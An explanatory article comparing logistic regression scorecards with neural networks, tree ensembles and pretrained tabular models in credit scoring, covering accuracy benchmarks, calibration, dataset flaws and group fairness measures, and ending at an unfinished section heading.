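# Linear and nonlinear classifiers in credit scoring: accuracy, group outcomes and the quality of explanations

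## How credit scores are built and what makes a classifier linear

Credit scoring is the practice of using data about borrowers to predict whether they will repay. Banks, card issuers and mortgage lenders use the predictions to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (Valdrighi, Ribeiro et al., 2024) describes formulas that Durand published in 1941, which gave points for age, sex, occupation, steady employment and assets such as a bank account. Durand added up the points and compared the totals with how the loans had turned out. Many credit scores are still sums of points, which makes them linear models. Nonlinear models, such as neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, can pick up patterns that a sum of points misses. Switching to a nonlinear model can affect how accurate a lender's predictions are, which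 groups of people it refuses, and whether it can give a refused applicant the true reason.

### From past loans to a decision

Lenders build credit scores from past loans whose outcomes are known. For each loan, the lender keeps what it knew about the borrower at the start, such as income, debts and earlier late payments, along with a yes-or-no label for whether the borrower defaulted. The lender chooses what counts as default, which might be a payment 60 or 90 days late, or only a loan it has written off. An algorithm then fits a function that turns the inputs into a number close to the label. For a new applicant, the function returns a probability of default (PD), the predicted chance that the borrower fails to repay within a set period.

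The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) explains that US lending rules distinguish credit scoring from the older method, in which a loan officer reads the file and forms a judgement. The Board describes a scoring system as evaluating creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant.

A lender can pick a cut-off for the PD, say 20%, and refuse everyone above it. According to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) of the FDIC, a US bank regulator, each bank sets its cut-off based on how much risk it is willing to take. The lender can also use the PD to set the interest rate. If it expects to lose 60% of the balance whenever a borrower defaults, a PD of 5% means an expected loss of 3% of the loan, and the interest has to cover that on top of the other costs. Because the rate depends on the PD itself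 and not only on which side of a cut-off it falls, a model whose PDs are all a third too low can rank applicants well and still lead the lender to charge them the wrong rates.

A lender learns how a loan turned out only if it made the loan. Valdrighi and colleagues call this a basic limitation of credit models, and one that most affects people with little banking history. Today's refusals also determine which outcomes later models can learn from, a point that *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) makes about repeated applications. Suppose a lender has for years refused anyone with more than three missed payments. A linear model will extend its straight line to such people, and a tree ensemble will give them roughly the PD of the nearest borrowers it did see, but neither model has any evidence of how they would repay. Statisticians can estimate the missing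 outcomes using methods called reject inference, but the estimates rest on assumptions that the lender cannot check from its own records.

### Logistic regression, and one added term

Logistic regression is the usual linear classifier in credit. It works on the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and sets them equal to a weighted sum of the inputs:

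log(PD / (1 − PD)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d

If z is the right-hand side of the equation, solving for the probability gives PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The algorithm finds the weights b, or coefficients, that make the observed defaults and repayments most likely.

Two inputs are enough to show how it behaves. Let u be credit utilisation, the share of a borrower's card limits in use, and m the number of missed payments, both standardised, so that 0 is the average borrower and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. Take the model

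log-odds = −2 + 0.8u + 0.6m

An applicant with u = 1 and m = 2 has log-odds of −2 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 0. Log-odds of 0 mean even odds, so the PD is 50%.

Raising u by one adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2. This multiplier is the odds ratio of utilisation, and in a linear model it is the same for every borrower. The change in the PD varies between borrowers. Going from u = 0 to u = 1 adds 11 percentage points for a borrower with m = 0 and 19 points for one with m = 2, because the S-curve is steeper in the middle. The inputs do not interact on the log-odds scale, even though the effect of u on the PD depends on m.

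A nonlinear model can contain a real one. Add a single term to the same formula:

log-odds = −2 + 0.8u + 0.6m + 0.5um

Now high utilisation matters more for people who have also missed payments. The odds ratio for u becomes e^(0.8 + 0.5m), which is still 2.2 at m = 0 but about 6 at m = 2.

| Applicant | PD, linear model | PD, nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0, m = 0 | 12% | 12% |
| u = 1, m = 0 | 23% | 23% |
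| u = 0, m = 2 | 31% | 31% |
| u = 1, m = 2 | 50% | 73% |
| u = −1, m = −1 | 3% | 5% |

The two models agree whenever either input is at its average and differ otherwise. In the last row, the borrower is better than average on both inputs, but the extra term still raises the PD because the product of two negative numbers is positive. This effect comes from the formula and is unlikely to be true of real borrowers, so a lender reviewing the model would want to catch it.

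### What scorecards do to income and age

In practice lenders seldom feed raw income or age into the formula. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, describe the usual routine. The analyst cuts each input into a handful of bins and replaces each value with the weight of evidence of its bin:

WOE = log(share of all defaulters who fall in the bin / share of all repayers who fall in it)

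A bin that holds 20% of the defaulters and 10% of the repayers gets the value log 2, or 0.69. Logistic regression then takes these values as inputs, and a last step converts the log-odds into points. Bücker and colleagues scaled their scores so that odds of 50 repayers to one defaulter gave 500 points and every doubling of the odds added 20. On that scale, the applicant with u = 1 and m = 2 scores about 387 under the linear model above and about 358 under the nonlinear one.

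Binning lets the model capture relationships that are not straight lines. If borrowers under 25 and over 65 default more often than those in between, the bins can reflect that pattern, and the score is still a sum with one entry per input. The analyst can also choose bins that remove a change in direction. In the home-equity loan data that Bücker and colleagues used, the default rate did not consistently rise or fall with the time since a borrower's last delinquency. The rules of the competition that supplied the data required a consistent direction, so Bücker and colleagues merged two bins by hand.

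*A Descriptive Study of Variable Discretization and Cost-Sensitive Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Ray and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the transformation can matter, using data on 150,000 borrowers from a public contest. Utilisation in that file should run from 0 to about 1, but its largest value is 50,708. Among the roughly 12,000 borrowers with practically no utilisation, 2.8% became seriously delinquent. The rate fell to 1.2% in the group with the next-lowest utilisation and reached 39% in the group with the highest. A straight line through the raw values cannot fit a rate that falls and then rises, and with outliers this large the fitted coefficient was almost exactly zero. Binning the same five inputs raised the AUC of logistic regression (a measure of ranking, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from 0.68 to 0.83.

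That gain probably overstates how much bending the inputs contributes by itself. Giving defaulters more weight during fitting had already raised the AUC to 0.79 on the raw inputs, and the raw-input models also excluded every borrower with missing data. Still, comparing a neural network with logistic regression on raw inputs means comparing it with a model that few lenders would use.

Binning u and m separately cannot capture an interaction between them. However finely the analyst cuts each input, the log-odds remain a function of u plus a function of m. For any such sum, the value at (1, 2) minus the value at (1, 0) minus the value at (0, 2) plus the value at (0, 0) is zero. For the linear model above, it is 0 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 2 = 0. For the nonlinear model, it is 1 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 2 = 1, so no binning of the separate inputs can reproduce that model.

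The analyst could compute the product um and give it to logistic regression as a third input. The result would be a linear classifier with the same PDs as the nonlinear model. So "linear" describes a model relative to the inputs it receives. In practice, an analyst using a linear model has to find the right interaction among the 190 possible pairs of 20 inputs, whereas a network or a tree ensemble searches for it automatically.

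Despite that, logistic regression became the standard. Bücker and colleagues say this is because auditors are used to reading it, banks can monitor it one variable at a time, and the score is a sum, so staff can break a refusal down into its parts when a customer asks for an explanation, which the law often requires them to give. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 kinds of classifier, many of them far newer than logistic regression, and still remarked that only linear models have any claim to be the industry standard.

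### Neural networks and tree ensembles

A feed-forward neural network is a set of small weighted sums with a kink between them. Here is one with two inputs and two intermediate "hidden" nodes, small enough to work by hand:

1. The first node computes h₁ = max(0, 0.5u + 0.5m).
2. The second computes h₂ = max(0, u + m − 2).
3. The output node adds them up: log-odds = −2 + 1.2h₁ + 1.2h₂.
4. The S-curve turns the log-odds into a PD.

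For u = 1 and m = 2, the nodes give 1.5 and 1, the log-odds are 1 and the PD is 73%. The model with the product term gives the same PD at this point, although it is a different function. The network's PD is 20% for u = 1 and m = 0, and 31% for u = 0 and m = 2. The second node is zero in both of these cases because it is above zero only when the two inputs together exceed 2. This lets the network represent a combination of the inputs without anyone specifying it in advance.

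The kink created by "max(0, …)" makes the network nonlinear. Without it, the formula would reduce to −4.4 + 1.8u + 1.8m, an ordinary linear model. Networks for real credit data have many more nodes, often in several layers, and their weights are set by training. Training starts from random weights, then repeatedly computes PDs for past loans, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Because the starting weights are random, two runs on the same data can end with different weights.

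Tree ensembles are another kind of nonlinear classifier. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether u is above 0.5 and then, only for those above it, whether m is above 1, and it gives everyone in the same leaf the same prediction. Because the second test depends on the result of the first, a tree can capture interactions between inputs. A single tree tends to overfit its training data, so a random forest grows many trees, each on a random resample of the loans and with a random choice of inputs at each split, and combines their predictions. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. With either method, the final PD may come from hundreds of trees, and there is no short list of coefficients to read.

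### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is nearly useless as a measure when defaults are rare. If 6.7% of the borrowers in a portfolio default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 93.3% of the time.

Credit researchers mostly report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Suppose a model gives two defaulters PDs of 73% and 20%, and three repayers PDs of 50%, 10% and 5%. It ranks the defaulter as riskier in five of the six possible defaulter-repayer pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off or on the level of the PDs, so halving every PD would leave it unchanged.

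The Brier score depends on the level of the PD. It is the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and lower is better. Adding an interaction term improves the score only if the interaction is real. For example, the linear model gives the applicant with u = 1 and m = 2 a PD of 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the applicant defaults. The nonlinear model's PD of 73% scores 0.07 if the applicant defaults and 0.53 if not. Its average is about 0.20 if such applicants default 73% of the time, which is better than the linear model's 0.25, but 0.30 if they default half the time, which is worse.

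Brier scores from different portfolios are hard to compare because rare defaults make them small. With a 6.7% default rate, giving everyone a PD of 6.7% already scores 0.06. A model with a good AUC can still produce PDs that are too high or too low overall. In the tests by Baesens and colleagues, the model with the highest average AUC predicted too few defaults in all 14 default datasets.

### Four public datasets and their faults

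Lenders rarely publish loan records, so researchers rely on a few old datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness in machine learning. The German Credit dataset appeared in 35 of them, and COMPAS, a dataset about crime, appeared in 81.

German Credit has 20 inputs for each of 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany, dating from 1973 to 1975. It includes only loans that the bank granted. The 300 bad loans are heavily oversampled, so PDs from a model trained on the file are far too high for the bank's real customers. A test on a tenth of the file contains only about 30 defaulters, so an AUC of around 0.76 has a standard error of between 0.05 and 0.06. That is larger than many of the differences between models that people have used the data to demonstrate.

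The German Credit dataset's documentation was wrong for years. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release, warns that a borrower's sex can't be recovered from the data, because women who are or have been married share a code with single men. Many fairness studies had already used sex from this dataset, and Fabris and colleagues found some that continued to do so after the correction. The original documentation also reversed the code for foreign workers, which made nearly all the borrowers look foreign. Swapping labels this way doesn't change a model's predictions, but it reverses the meaning of explanations that use those labels.

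Give Me Some Credit comes from a 2011 contest on the platform Kaggle. KDnuggets' *Give Me Some Credit* (2011) announced data on 250,000 borrowers, and Zhang and colleagues used the 150,000 with published outcomes. The dataset has ten inputs and a label that Empulse's *2011 Kaggle competition Give Me Some Credit* defines as falling 90 days or more behind on payments, which 6.7% of borrowers did. Nearly a fifth of the records lack income or the number of dependents, and researchers handle these gaps differently. Empulse's version has only 112,915 borrowers, so two papers that name this dataset may not have used the same people. Apart from family size, age is the only demographic trait suitable for comparing groups.

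The Taiwan credit card data cover 30,000 cardholders, about 22% of whom defaulted. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) lists 23 inputs, including sex, education, marital status, age, and monthly bills, payments and repayment status from April to September 2005. These people already had cards, and the most predictive inputs describe their repayment history, which a lender would not know in the same detail for a new applicant. The official list of codes has four education levels, while the copy in Hugging Face's *Default of Credit Card Clients Dataset* has two more, both marked "unknown", and some records have a code of 0 that neither list explains.

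COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica matched its scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records and published the data. The dataset appears in debates about credit models because it records race, which none of the three credit files does. Its label is a new arrest within two years, and arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Fabris and colleagues point out that a model with equal error rates across groups when measured against these labels may have unequal error rates when measured against actual offending. They also list clerical mismatches and input variables that leak the outcome.

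ProPublica also made a plainer mistake in its two-year file of 7,214 people. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) plots these people by the date of their COMPAS screening. The file should have excluded everyone screened after 1 April 2014, because the records ended two years later. ProPublica correctly dropped the late entrants who had no new arrest, but kept 998 who had been arrested again. This raised the reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% after Barenstein's correction. The false positive rate did not change, because it counts only people without a new arrest, and the false negative rate barely changed. The share of people rated high-risk who were arrested again changed substantially, as would any probability predicted by a model trained on the uncorrected file.

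## How much accuracy nonlinear models add

Nonlinear models predict default more accurately than logistic regression, by a margin that depends a good deal on which nonlinear model the lender has in mind. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) opens with the common claim that this margin is too large for institutions to give up, but soon afterwards, in summarising the benchmarks, calls it "material but not overwhelming". Three decades of comparisons fit the second description better. The size of the margin matters because many people who write about credit models hold that a lender must choose between predicting default accurately and explaining its decisions. Their argument assumes that nonlinear models predict default much better than logistic regression and that lenders cannot explain them properly. If the first assumption is wrong, a lender can keep its scorecard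 and lose little accuracy.

### Comparisons before 2026

Researchers began testing neural networks against linear scorecards in the 1990s. According to Fang and colleagues' summary of the early work, Desai and colleagues found in 1996 that networks were modestly but consistently better than linear models at separating good credit-union borrowers from bad ones, and West found in 2000 that carefully tuned networks generally beat logistic regression. The tuning matters to the comparison because researchers who spend weeks adjusting a network seldom spend as long on the baseline.

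Baesens, Van Gestel and colleagues (2003) ran a broader test in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*, using eight real datasets, some of them from large banks in the Benelux countries and the UK. Neural networks performed slightly better than logistic regression. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues published an update in 2015 under the same main title, comparing 41 classifiers on eight datasets of 690 to 150,000 borrowers. For each of six measures, including the AUC and the Brier score, they ranked the classifiers from 1 (best) to 41 on each dataset and averaged the ranks.

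| Classifier (2015) | Average rank, AUC | Average rank, Brier score | Average rank, all six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best combined ensemble | 7.7 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| Random forest | 14.7 | 12.6 | 14.8 |
| Neural network | 16.2 | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.6 |

The network ranked borrowers a little better than logistic regression but gave much worse PDs, and overall the two were nearly level. The single tree, which is as nonlinear as the network, did far worse than both. The best ensemble beat logistic regression by a statistically significant margin on every measure. Lessmann and colleagues therefore disagree with researchers who had taken results like those of the network and the tree as evidence that complex models add little. The ensemble combines models selected from about a thousand fitted models of many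 kinds, so a lender using it would have a great deal to explain. Ranks don't show the size of a difference. When many classifiers have similar scores, losing 0.005 of AUC can drop a classifier ten places.

By 2021 deep networks, which have many layers, had transformed image and language processing. In *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*, Gunnarsson and colleagues tested whether they would do the same for tables of loan data. According to a 2026 account by Baesens and colleagues, the study concluded that deep learning had more potential for using new kinds of data, such as text, than for modelling the tables lenders already use.

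### Hand's case for simple models

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argues that a simple model captures most of the available accuracy, and that the additional gain from more complex models is too small to persist in real lending.

The argument starts from diminishing returns, which Hand illustrates with ordinary regression. Suppose that each of d inputs has correlation τ with the outcome and ρ with every other input. Together they explain this share of the variance in the outcome:

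dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input, one input explains 25% of the variance in the outcome. Because the inputs overlap, a second adds only 8 percentage points and a third adds 4, although each would explain 25% alone. Hand thinks model complexity behaves the same way, because a simple model picks up the large features of the data and leaves less for later refinements to pick up.

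To check this, Hand drew ten datasets at random from a collection of published comparisons and looked up the lowest error rate anyone had reported on each. Hand used linear discriminant analysis, a linear classifier from 1936, as the simple model. The baseline was always guessing the largest class, and Hand calculated what share of the best model's improvement over that baseline the linear model achieved. On diabetes data, for example, the error rate was 35.0% for guessing, 22.1% for the linear model and 19.8% for the best model, so the linear model achieved 12.9 of the 15.2 percentage points of improvement, or 85%. That was the lowest share of the ten, and on seven datasets the share exceeded 90%.

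None of the ten datasets concerns credit, and the measure makes the linear model look closer to the best method than it is. On the image data in Hand's table, the linear model has a share of 91% but makes about six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% against 1.4%). Hand credits this point to Willi Sauerbrei.

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, raised a different objection, that error rates are similar partly because a classifier can make few errors without estimating probabilities accurately. If one model gives a borrower a PD of 5% and another gives 20%, both predict repayment at a 50% cut-off and score the same, but a lender would charge very different interest rates. In credit, the order of cases is often what matters, and Hand, replying in *Rejoinder*, concedes that modern methods may well rank cases more accurately in such problems.

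Hand's other argument, which is specific to lending, is that the borrowers change. Using records of unsecured two-year loans that a UK bank made between 1993 and 1997, Hand built a linear model and a decision tree on half of the first 5,000 customers, then applied both to later ones. The tree performed better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. The bank had to wait two years to learn how the first 5,000 loans ended, and by then it was considering roughly its 40,000th customer. The tree's advantage would therefore have been fading just as the bank could first use the tree.

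This result comes from one bank and one tree, and single trees did badly in the 2015 ranks even without any change in the borrowers, so it doesn't show that a modern ensemble would also lose its lead. But the usual benchmarks can't rule that out, because they split the records at random, so the test borrowers come from the same period as the training borrowers. The paper on the largest recent benchmark, which also splits at random, recommends that future benchmarks also test on later periods and on other lenders.

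### The 2026 benchmark

Baesens and colleagues ran their 33 classifiers on 14 datasets, 12 public and two private, each containing between 1,000 and 532,428 loans. The datasets include German Credit, Give Me Some Credit and the Taiwan card data, and their default rates range from 6.7% to 40%. They tested each classifier by five-fold cross-validation, which meant dividing a dataset into five parts, predicting each part from the other four and averaging the results. For models with adjustable settings, they tried 20 combinations in each fold. They ran the pretrained models with their standard settings.

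| Model (2026) | Type | Mean AUC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained network | 0.764 | 0.125 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 | 0.133 |
| T2G-Former | Network designed for tables | 0.749 | 0.131 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Plain neural network | 0.740 | 0.134 |
| Random forest | Trees on random resamples | 0.739 | 0.136 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.725 | 0.135 |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 0.715 | 0.144 |

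Logistic regression's AUC is 0.025 lower than the plain network's, 0.035 lower than CatBoost's and 0.050 lower than TabPFN-3's. Hand's calculation can be applied to these results by taking guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, as the starting point. Logistic regression improves on guessing by 0.215 and TabPFN-3 by 0.264, so logistic regression achieves 81% of TabPFN-3's gain. It achieves 86% of CatBoost's. Simple models therefore provide most of the gain in accuracy on credit data, but a smaller share than in most of Hand's examples.

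TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets, so the evidence for that gap is strong. The gap between CatBoost and logistic regression is less certain. Baesens and colleagues used a rank-based test to compare the best model of each family with logistic regression, and found no significant difference among CatBoost, T2G-Former and logistic regression. With only 14 datasets, such a test can easily miss a real difference, so this result does not show that the three perform equally well.

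The logistic regression in this benchmark is also weaker than a bank's scorecard. The researchers standardised the numeric inputs but did not bin them, and binning alone can make a large difference, as it did when Zhang and colleagues applied it to Give Me Some Credit. A good analyst can also recover some interactions by building separate scorecards for different segments of borrowers. Hand quotes the "ping-pong theorem" of Bruce Hoadley, a scorecard builder. Hoadley said that if his team showed its best result to Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests, Breiman would beat it with a forest, and if Breiman then showed them the forest's result, they would beat it with a segmented scorecard. Some of the measured gap between model classes is therefore due to differences in the effort put into the models. Nobody has run this benchmark with properly built scorecards, so the 0.035 is probably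 too high an estimate of what a bank would gain by switching to CatBoost, but it is unclear by how much.

For most of the period, tree ensembles were a stronger choice than neural networks in credit scoring, so it has been misleading to write "neural network" to mean "nonlinear model", as people often do. Pratama and Tseng give a standard explanation: a tree splits each input at sharp cutoffs, which suits data full of grade bands and debt-ratio limits. In their test on 32,581 loans, random forest and XGBoost beat all four neural networks they trained.

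The 2026 averages show a less clear pattern. The plain network slightly outperforms random forest and clearly beats XGBoost, and T2G-Former matches CatBoost. XGBoost, one of the best-known tree ensembles, scores only 0.011 above logistic regression, while CatBoost, another tree ensemble, beats XGBoost by more than twice that margin. TabNet, a deep network designed for tables, scores 0.714, slightly below logistic regression. A lender that replaces its scorecard with a nonlinear model could therefore gain five points of AUC or none, depending on the model. The top model is now a neural network, although it works in an unusual way.

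### How a pretrained model predicts default

A pretrained tabular model finishes training before it receives any of the lender's loans. TabPFN-3 is trained on artificial tables of inputs and outcomes, which a program generates from randomly drawn rules of cause and effect. The network learns to predict the outcomes of some rows in each table from the other rows and their outcomes. After a very large number of tables, the designers freeze the weights. To score an applicant, a lender enters its past loans and their outcomes along with the applicant's row, and the network returns a PD in a single pass. The past loans are part of the input, like documents pasted into a chatbot, and don't change the weights.

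The network approximates a Bayesian average over all the rules that could have produced the lender's table. Suppose, for example, that the invented tables came from only two equally common kinds of world. In one, people with a recent late payment default 40% of the time, and in the other 10%. The lender's table contains three such people, two of whom defaulted. That result has a probability of 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288 in the first world and 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027 in the second, so the first world is now 91% likely. The PD for the next such applicant is 0.91 × 40% + 0.09 × 10%, or about 37%. The table's raw default rate of 67% is a poor guide because it comes from only three borrowers, whereas with 3,000 borrowers the prior would hardly matter.

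A model pretrained on only these two worlds can never predict a default rate above 40%, even if such people in fact default 67% of the time. Real pretraining covers far more possibilities, but Baesens and colleagues warn that predictions can be less accurate where a lender's portfolio behaves unlike anything in the invented tables. Performance also varies between models. The original TabPFN, from 2023, averaged 0.703, below logistic regression.

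TabPFN-3 was pretrained only on synthetic tables, so unlike a model pretrained on real data, it cannot have memorised the outcomes of these loans.

### Small samples and rare defaults

CatBoost's advantage over logistic regression is smaller when a lender has few past loans, as when it launches a new product, or few defaults, as when its customers are careful.

To test the effect of sample size, Baesens and colleagues took the nine datasets with at least 30,000 loans and reduced each in steps, using default settings for every model. At 750 records, logistic regression had a mean AUC of 0.673 and CatBoost 0.677, a negligible difference, while the pretrained model TabPFN-3 reached 0.700. At 30,000 records, CatBoost reached 0.754 and TabPFN-3 0.763, so TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost fell from 0.023 to 0.009. An ordinary nonlinear model has to learn curved relationships and interactions from the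 lender's own records, and a few hundred records contain too little evidence of them. TabPFN-3 already has some information about such patterns from pretraining.

A second experiment removed defaulters from six large datasets until few remained:

| Share of loans in default | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

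CatBoost lost 0.087 and logistic regression only 0.027, so the linear model ended up ahead. The evidence for this reversal is weak. In the Taiwan data, a default rate of 0.25% leaves about 59 defaulters, or 12 in each test fold, and the reversal does not appear in Baesens and colleagues' smoothed curves. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the disappearance of CatBoost's 0.054 lead.

The cause is probably that a tree ensemble keeps splitting the borrowers into smaller groups, and when there are only a few defaulters, most groups contain none. Logistic regression uses all the defaulters to estimate one coefficient per input. However, removing defaulters at random doesn't fully imitate a portfolio of safe borrowers, because the few defaults in such a portfolio may have unusual causes.

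### Calibration

Baesens and colleagues also compared each model's average PD with the actual default rate. The table gives the difference, averaged over the 14 datasets.

| Model | Actual default rate minus average PD, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.08 |
| TabICLv2 (another pretrained network) | +0.68 |
| TabPFN-3 | +1.42 |
| CatBoost | −1.27 |

Logistic regression comes out nearly unbiased for a mathematical reason. When the algorithm chooses the intercept b₀ that makes the observed outcomes most likely, the solution satisfies

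Σ (yᵢ − PDᵢ) = 0

where yᵢ is 1 if borrower i defaulted and 0 if not. The PDs of the training loans therefore add up to exactly the number of defaults, and new loans from the same population come close. This fixes only the total. If high utilisation and missed payments really do interact, a linear model without that term can give PDs that are too low for borrowers with both problems and too high for others, while the average stays right.

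TabPFN-3 is not constrained by such an equation, and it predicted too few defaults on every dataset. A bias of 1.42 percentage points is serious when a lender uses the predictions to set interest rates or to decide how much capital to hold against losses. If the lender loses 60% of the balance on each default, it would underestimate its losses by about 85 cents for every $100 lent. CatBoost predicts too many defaults on average, although the direction of its bias varies between datasets. A lender that uses the predictions only to approve or refuse loans can offset either bias by moving the cut-off.

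The usual remedy is to recalibrate. In Platt scaling, the lender uses loans that the model has not used to fit a new formula, log-odds = a + b × (the model's log-odds). As long as b is positive, this changes neither the order of the borrowers nor the AUC. The bias of TabPFN-3 is therefore inconvenient but little reason to reject it, at least where a lender has enough defaults to estimate a and b. Baesens and colleagues leave to future research whether recalibration still works in portfolios with very few defaults, where TabPFN-3 has the most to offer.

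### What a few points of AUC are worth

Going from logistic regression's AUC of 0.715 to CatBoost's 0.750 raises the number of correctly ranked pairs from about 71 to 75 in every 100. To turn this into money, one has to assume something about how the scores spread out. Take 10,000 applicants, 10% of whom would default, and suppose that the scores of defaulters and of repayers follow two bell curves of equal width, set just far enough apart to produce each model's AUC. The lender can use a better model to cut its losses or to approve more people:

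| Model | Defaults if the lender approves 8,000 | Approvals if 7% of approved borrowers default |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (0.715) | 556 | 8,000 |
| Plain neural network (0.740) | 520 | 8,410 |
| CatBoost (0.750) | 505 | 8,540 |
| TabPFN-3 (0.764) | 483 | 8,710 |

Replacing logistic regression with CatBoost avoids 51 defaults, about 9% of the total. If each loan is for $10,000 and the lender loses 60% of it on default, the saving is $306,000 on $80 million lent, or 0.4%, which would matter to a large lender with thin margins. Alternatively, the lender could approve about 540 more people without raising its default rate. These figures are somewhat generous because they assume a baseline without binning and borrowers who do not change.

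Gains in AUC convert unevenly into savings. Pratama and Tseng tested their models on 6,517 real loans, of which 1,422 defaulted. Their best ensemble had an AUC 0.014 higher than random forest's, but at the chosen cut-offs it caught only six more defaulters and refused four fewer good applicants. If a missed default is counted as ten times as costly as refusing a good applicant, the ensemble's total cost was 1.7% lower.

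The step from logistic regression (0.866) to random forest (0.940) was far bigger. The random forest caught 103 more defaulters and refused 526 fewer good applicants, which cut the cost by 29% on the same ten-to-one assumption. This is the strongest case for nonlinear models in any of these studies, but the dataset is unusual. Its inputs include the lender's own risk grade and the interest rate it charged, which already reflect a judgement of the borrower. The logistic regression also received the grades, A to G, as a single number, without the binning that would have let risk change unevenly from one grade to the next.

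Pratama and Tseng conclude that lenders would gain more from choosing the cut-off well than from searching for a better model. They set each cut-off to maximise F1, a score that balances the share of defaulters caught against the share of refusals that are correct, which gave a cut-off of 0.362 for the ensemble. A lender for whom a missed default costs ten times as much as a lost good customer should refuse anyone whose PD exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. That rule works only if about 9% of borrowers given a PD of 9% actually default, and the ensemble, which ranked borrowers more accurately than any other model they tested, failed their calibration test.

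## How a change of model can widen or narrow the gap between groups

When a lender replaces its scorecard with a nonlinear model, the average estimated probability of default hardly changes, but many applicants' estimates rise or fall. If the increases are mostly in one demographic group, that group loses approvals or pays more than before, relative to everyone else, and it gains if the decreases are mostly there instead. The result depends on the model and on how the groups' inputs differ, and it can also change with how the gap is measured.

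### Four measures of the gap

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B a probability of default (PD) of either 10% or 40%. In group A, 800 people have the low PD and 200 have the high one. Group B splits evenly, with 500 people at each PD. Assuming the PDs are right in both groups, 160 members of group A (16%) and 250 members of group B (25%) would default on a loan.

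If the lender approves only applicants with the low PD, it approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. The adverse impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's, is 0.5/0.8, or 0.63. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) mentions an "80% rule" from the legal literature, under which a ratio of 0.8 or less counts as disparate impact. Demographic parity is stricter and requires the two approval rates to be equal.

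Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is a poor definition of fairness. A lender can satisfy it by choosing good borrowers in one group and bad ones in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. And if the groups default at different rates, even a lender that could predict repayment perfectly couldn't approve exactly the people who will repay under demographic parity. They propose equal opportunity instead, which requires the lender to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. In the example, the lender approves 720 of the 840 repayers in group A (86%) but 450 of the 750 in group B (60%).

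Calibration within groups requires that a tenth of the people with a PD of 10% default in each group, and likewise for every other PD. This is true here by construction. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) explains that calibration is a property of the scores and doesn't depend on what the lender decides. The other three measures also depend on the cut-off. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, point out that a model can therefore appear more or less fair when the lender moves the cut-off, even though its PDs stay the same.

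The lender in the example could keep the same PDs and approve some of the people in group B whose PD is 40%:

| Policy | Approved, A / B | Adverse impact ratio | Repayers approved, A / B | Default rate among the approved, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for both groups | 80% / 50% | 0.63 | 86% / 60% | 10% / 10% |
| Demographic parity | 80% / 80% | 1.00 | 86% / 84% | 10% / 21% |
| Equal opportunity | 80% / 82% | 1.03 | 86% / 86% | 10% / 22% |

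Demographic parity and the single cut-off both give some applicants a reasonable complaint. To reach parity, the lender has to approve 300 people in group B with a PD of 40% while refusing all 200 people in group A with the same PD. Under the single cut-off, it refuses 40% of the people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 14% in group A.

Hardt and colleagues compared policies like these on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, grouping people by race. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures are more illustrations than estimates of what a lender would lose, because the study counted people as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

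### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

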